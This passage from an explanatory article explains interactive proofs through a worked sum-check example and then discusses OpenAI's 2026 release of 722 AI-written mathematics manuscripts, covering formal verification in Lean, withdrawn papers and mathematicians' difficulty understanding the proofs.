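The method turns a claim into a statement about a very long sum and checks the sum without adding it up. For example, the formula f(x, y) = 2x + 3xy has the values 0, 0, 2 and 5 when x and y are each 0 or 1, so the total is 7. Suppose the prover claims this total and the checker wants to check it without computing all four values.

1. The checker asks for a formula in x alone that already includes both values of y. The prover gives 7x. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 0 + 7 = 7, which matches the claim.
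2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 10. The formula 7x gives 70, so the prover now has to defend the number 70.
3. The checker asks for the formula in y when x is 10. The prover gives 20 + 30y. With y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 20 + 50 = 70, which matches again.
4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 4. The prover's formula gives 140. The checker works out f(10, 4) himself, gets 20 + 120 = 140, and accepts the claim.

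If the prover had claimed a total of 8, it would have had to give a false formula in the first step, such as 8x. At the random number 10, that formula gives 80 instead of 70, so the prover would have needed another false formula to justify the 80. Different formulas of this kind agree at very few points, so a lie almost always leads to a wrong number that the checker can catch at the end. This saves no work with only four values, but with 20 variables there are about a million values, and the checker needs only 20 rounds and one calculation of his own.

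The theorem makes it possible in principle to trust some claims by a superintelligence without trusting the superintelligence. But it applies only to claims that people can state exactly, which excludes claims like "this law would make the country fairer". The checker's random choices also have to be unpredictable. If the colour-blind man's friend can see his hands in a mirror, her 20 correct answers aren't evidence that she can tell the colours apart.

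Even when the method works, the checker learns very little. He learns that the total is 7, but not why it matters or how to find the next one.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians now face this difference between checking and understanding on a large scale. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

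One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a human who proved this would win "an instant Fields Medal", according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, about 300 of the results came with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The checking program can be far simpler than the system that found the proof, much as the checker in an interactive proof can be far weaker than the prover.

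The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone tried to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defined "prime" to include every odd number. Lean would accept a very short proof that showed nothing about actual primes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that mathematicians still have to judge a result's assumptions and significance.

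The other manuscripts need ordinary checking. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. A representative said about half of the results were released without full verification.

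OpenAI says it found these mistakes in its own review. The independent mathematicians who advised it on the release hadn't endorsed the results, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A week after the release, researchers said validating everything could take years.

Understanding has come even more slowly. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the collection's solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin". Tom's Hardware reports that other researchers found nonsensical explanations and formulas, and some results that people had already proved. Some mathematicians doubt they can build on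 the work, because they can't see how the model arrived at it.

None of this shows that people can't understand the ideas. Proofs by humans can also take years to check. Experts took about three years to check Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture after he posted it in 2002 and 2003. The difficulty may also come from the teacher, since a badly written paper can make an ordinary idea impossible to follow. People edited the manuscript on the Riemann result to make it more readable, and OpenAI has promised better explanations and citations in future releases.

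Some proofs may stay hard to grasp however well they are written. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Georges Gonthier had a computer check a complete formal version of the proof in 2005, and hardly anyone doubts the theorem now. Mathematicians understand the proof's strategy, but nobody can hold all the cases in mind, and many would still like a shorter explanation of why four colours are enough.

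The way OpenAI released the manuscripts also made them hard to learn from. Schut and her colleagues kept only the concepts that a pupil had been able to learn, while OpenAI chose the results it considered significant. Go players improved once they had a program they could question, but mathematicians couldn't question the model that wrote the manuscripts. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups of results and didn't publish the prompts.

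OpenAI has said it will pay for workshops on understanding the results and is working toward releasing the model. If mathematicians can use it, researchers could have some study a proof with the model's help and others study it alone, then see which group can prove a related result without help.
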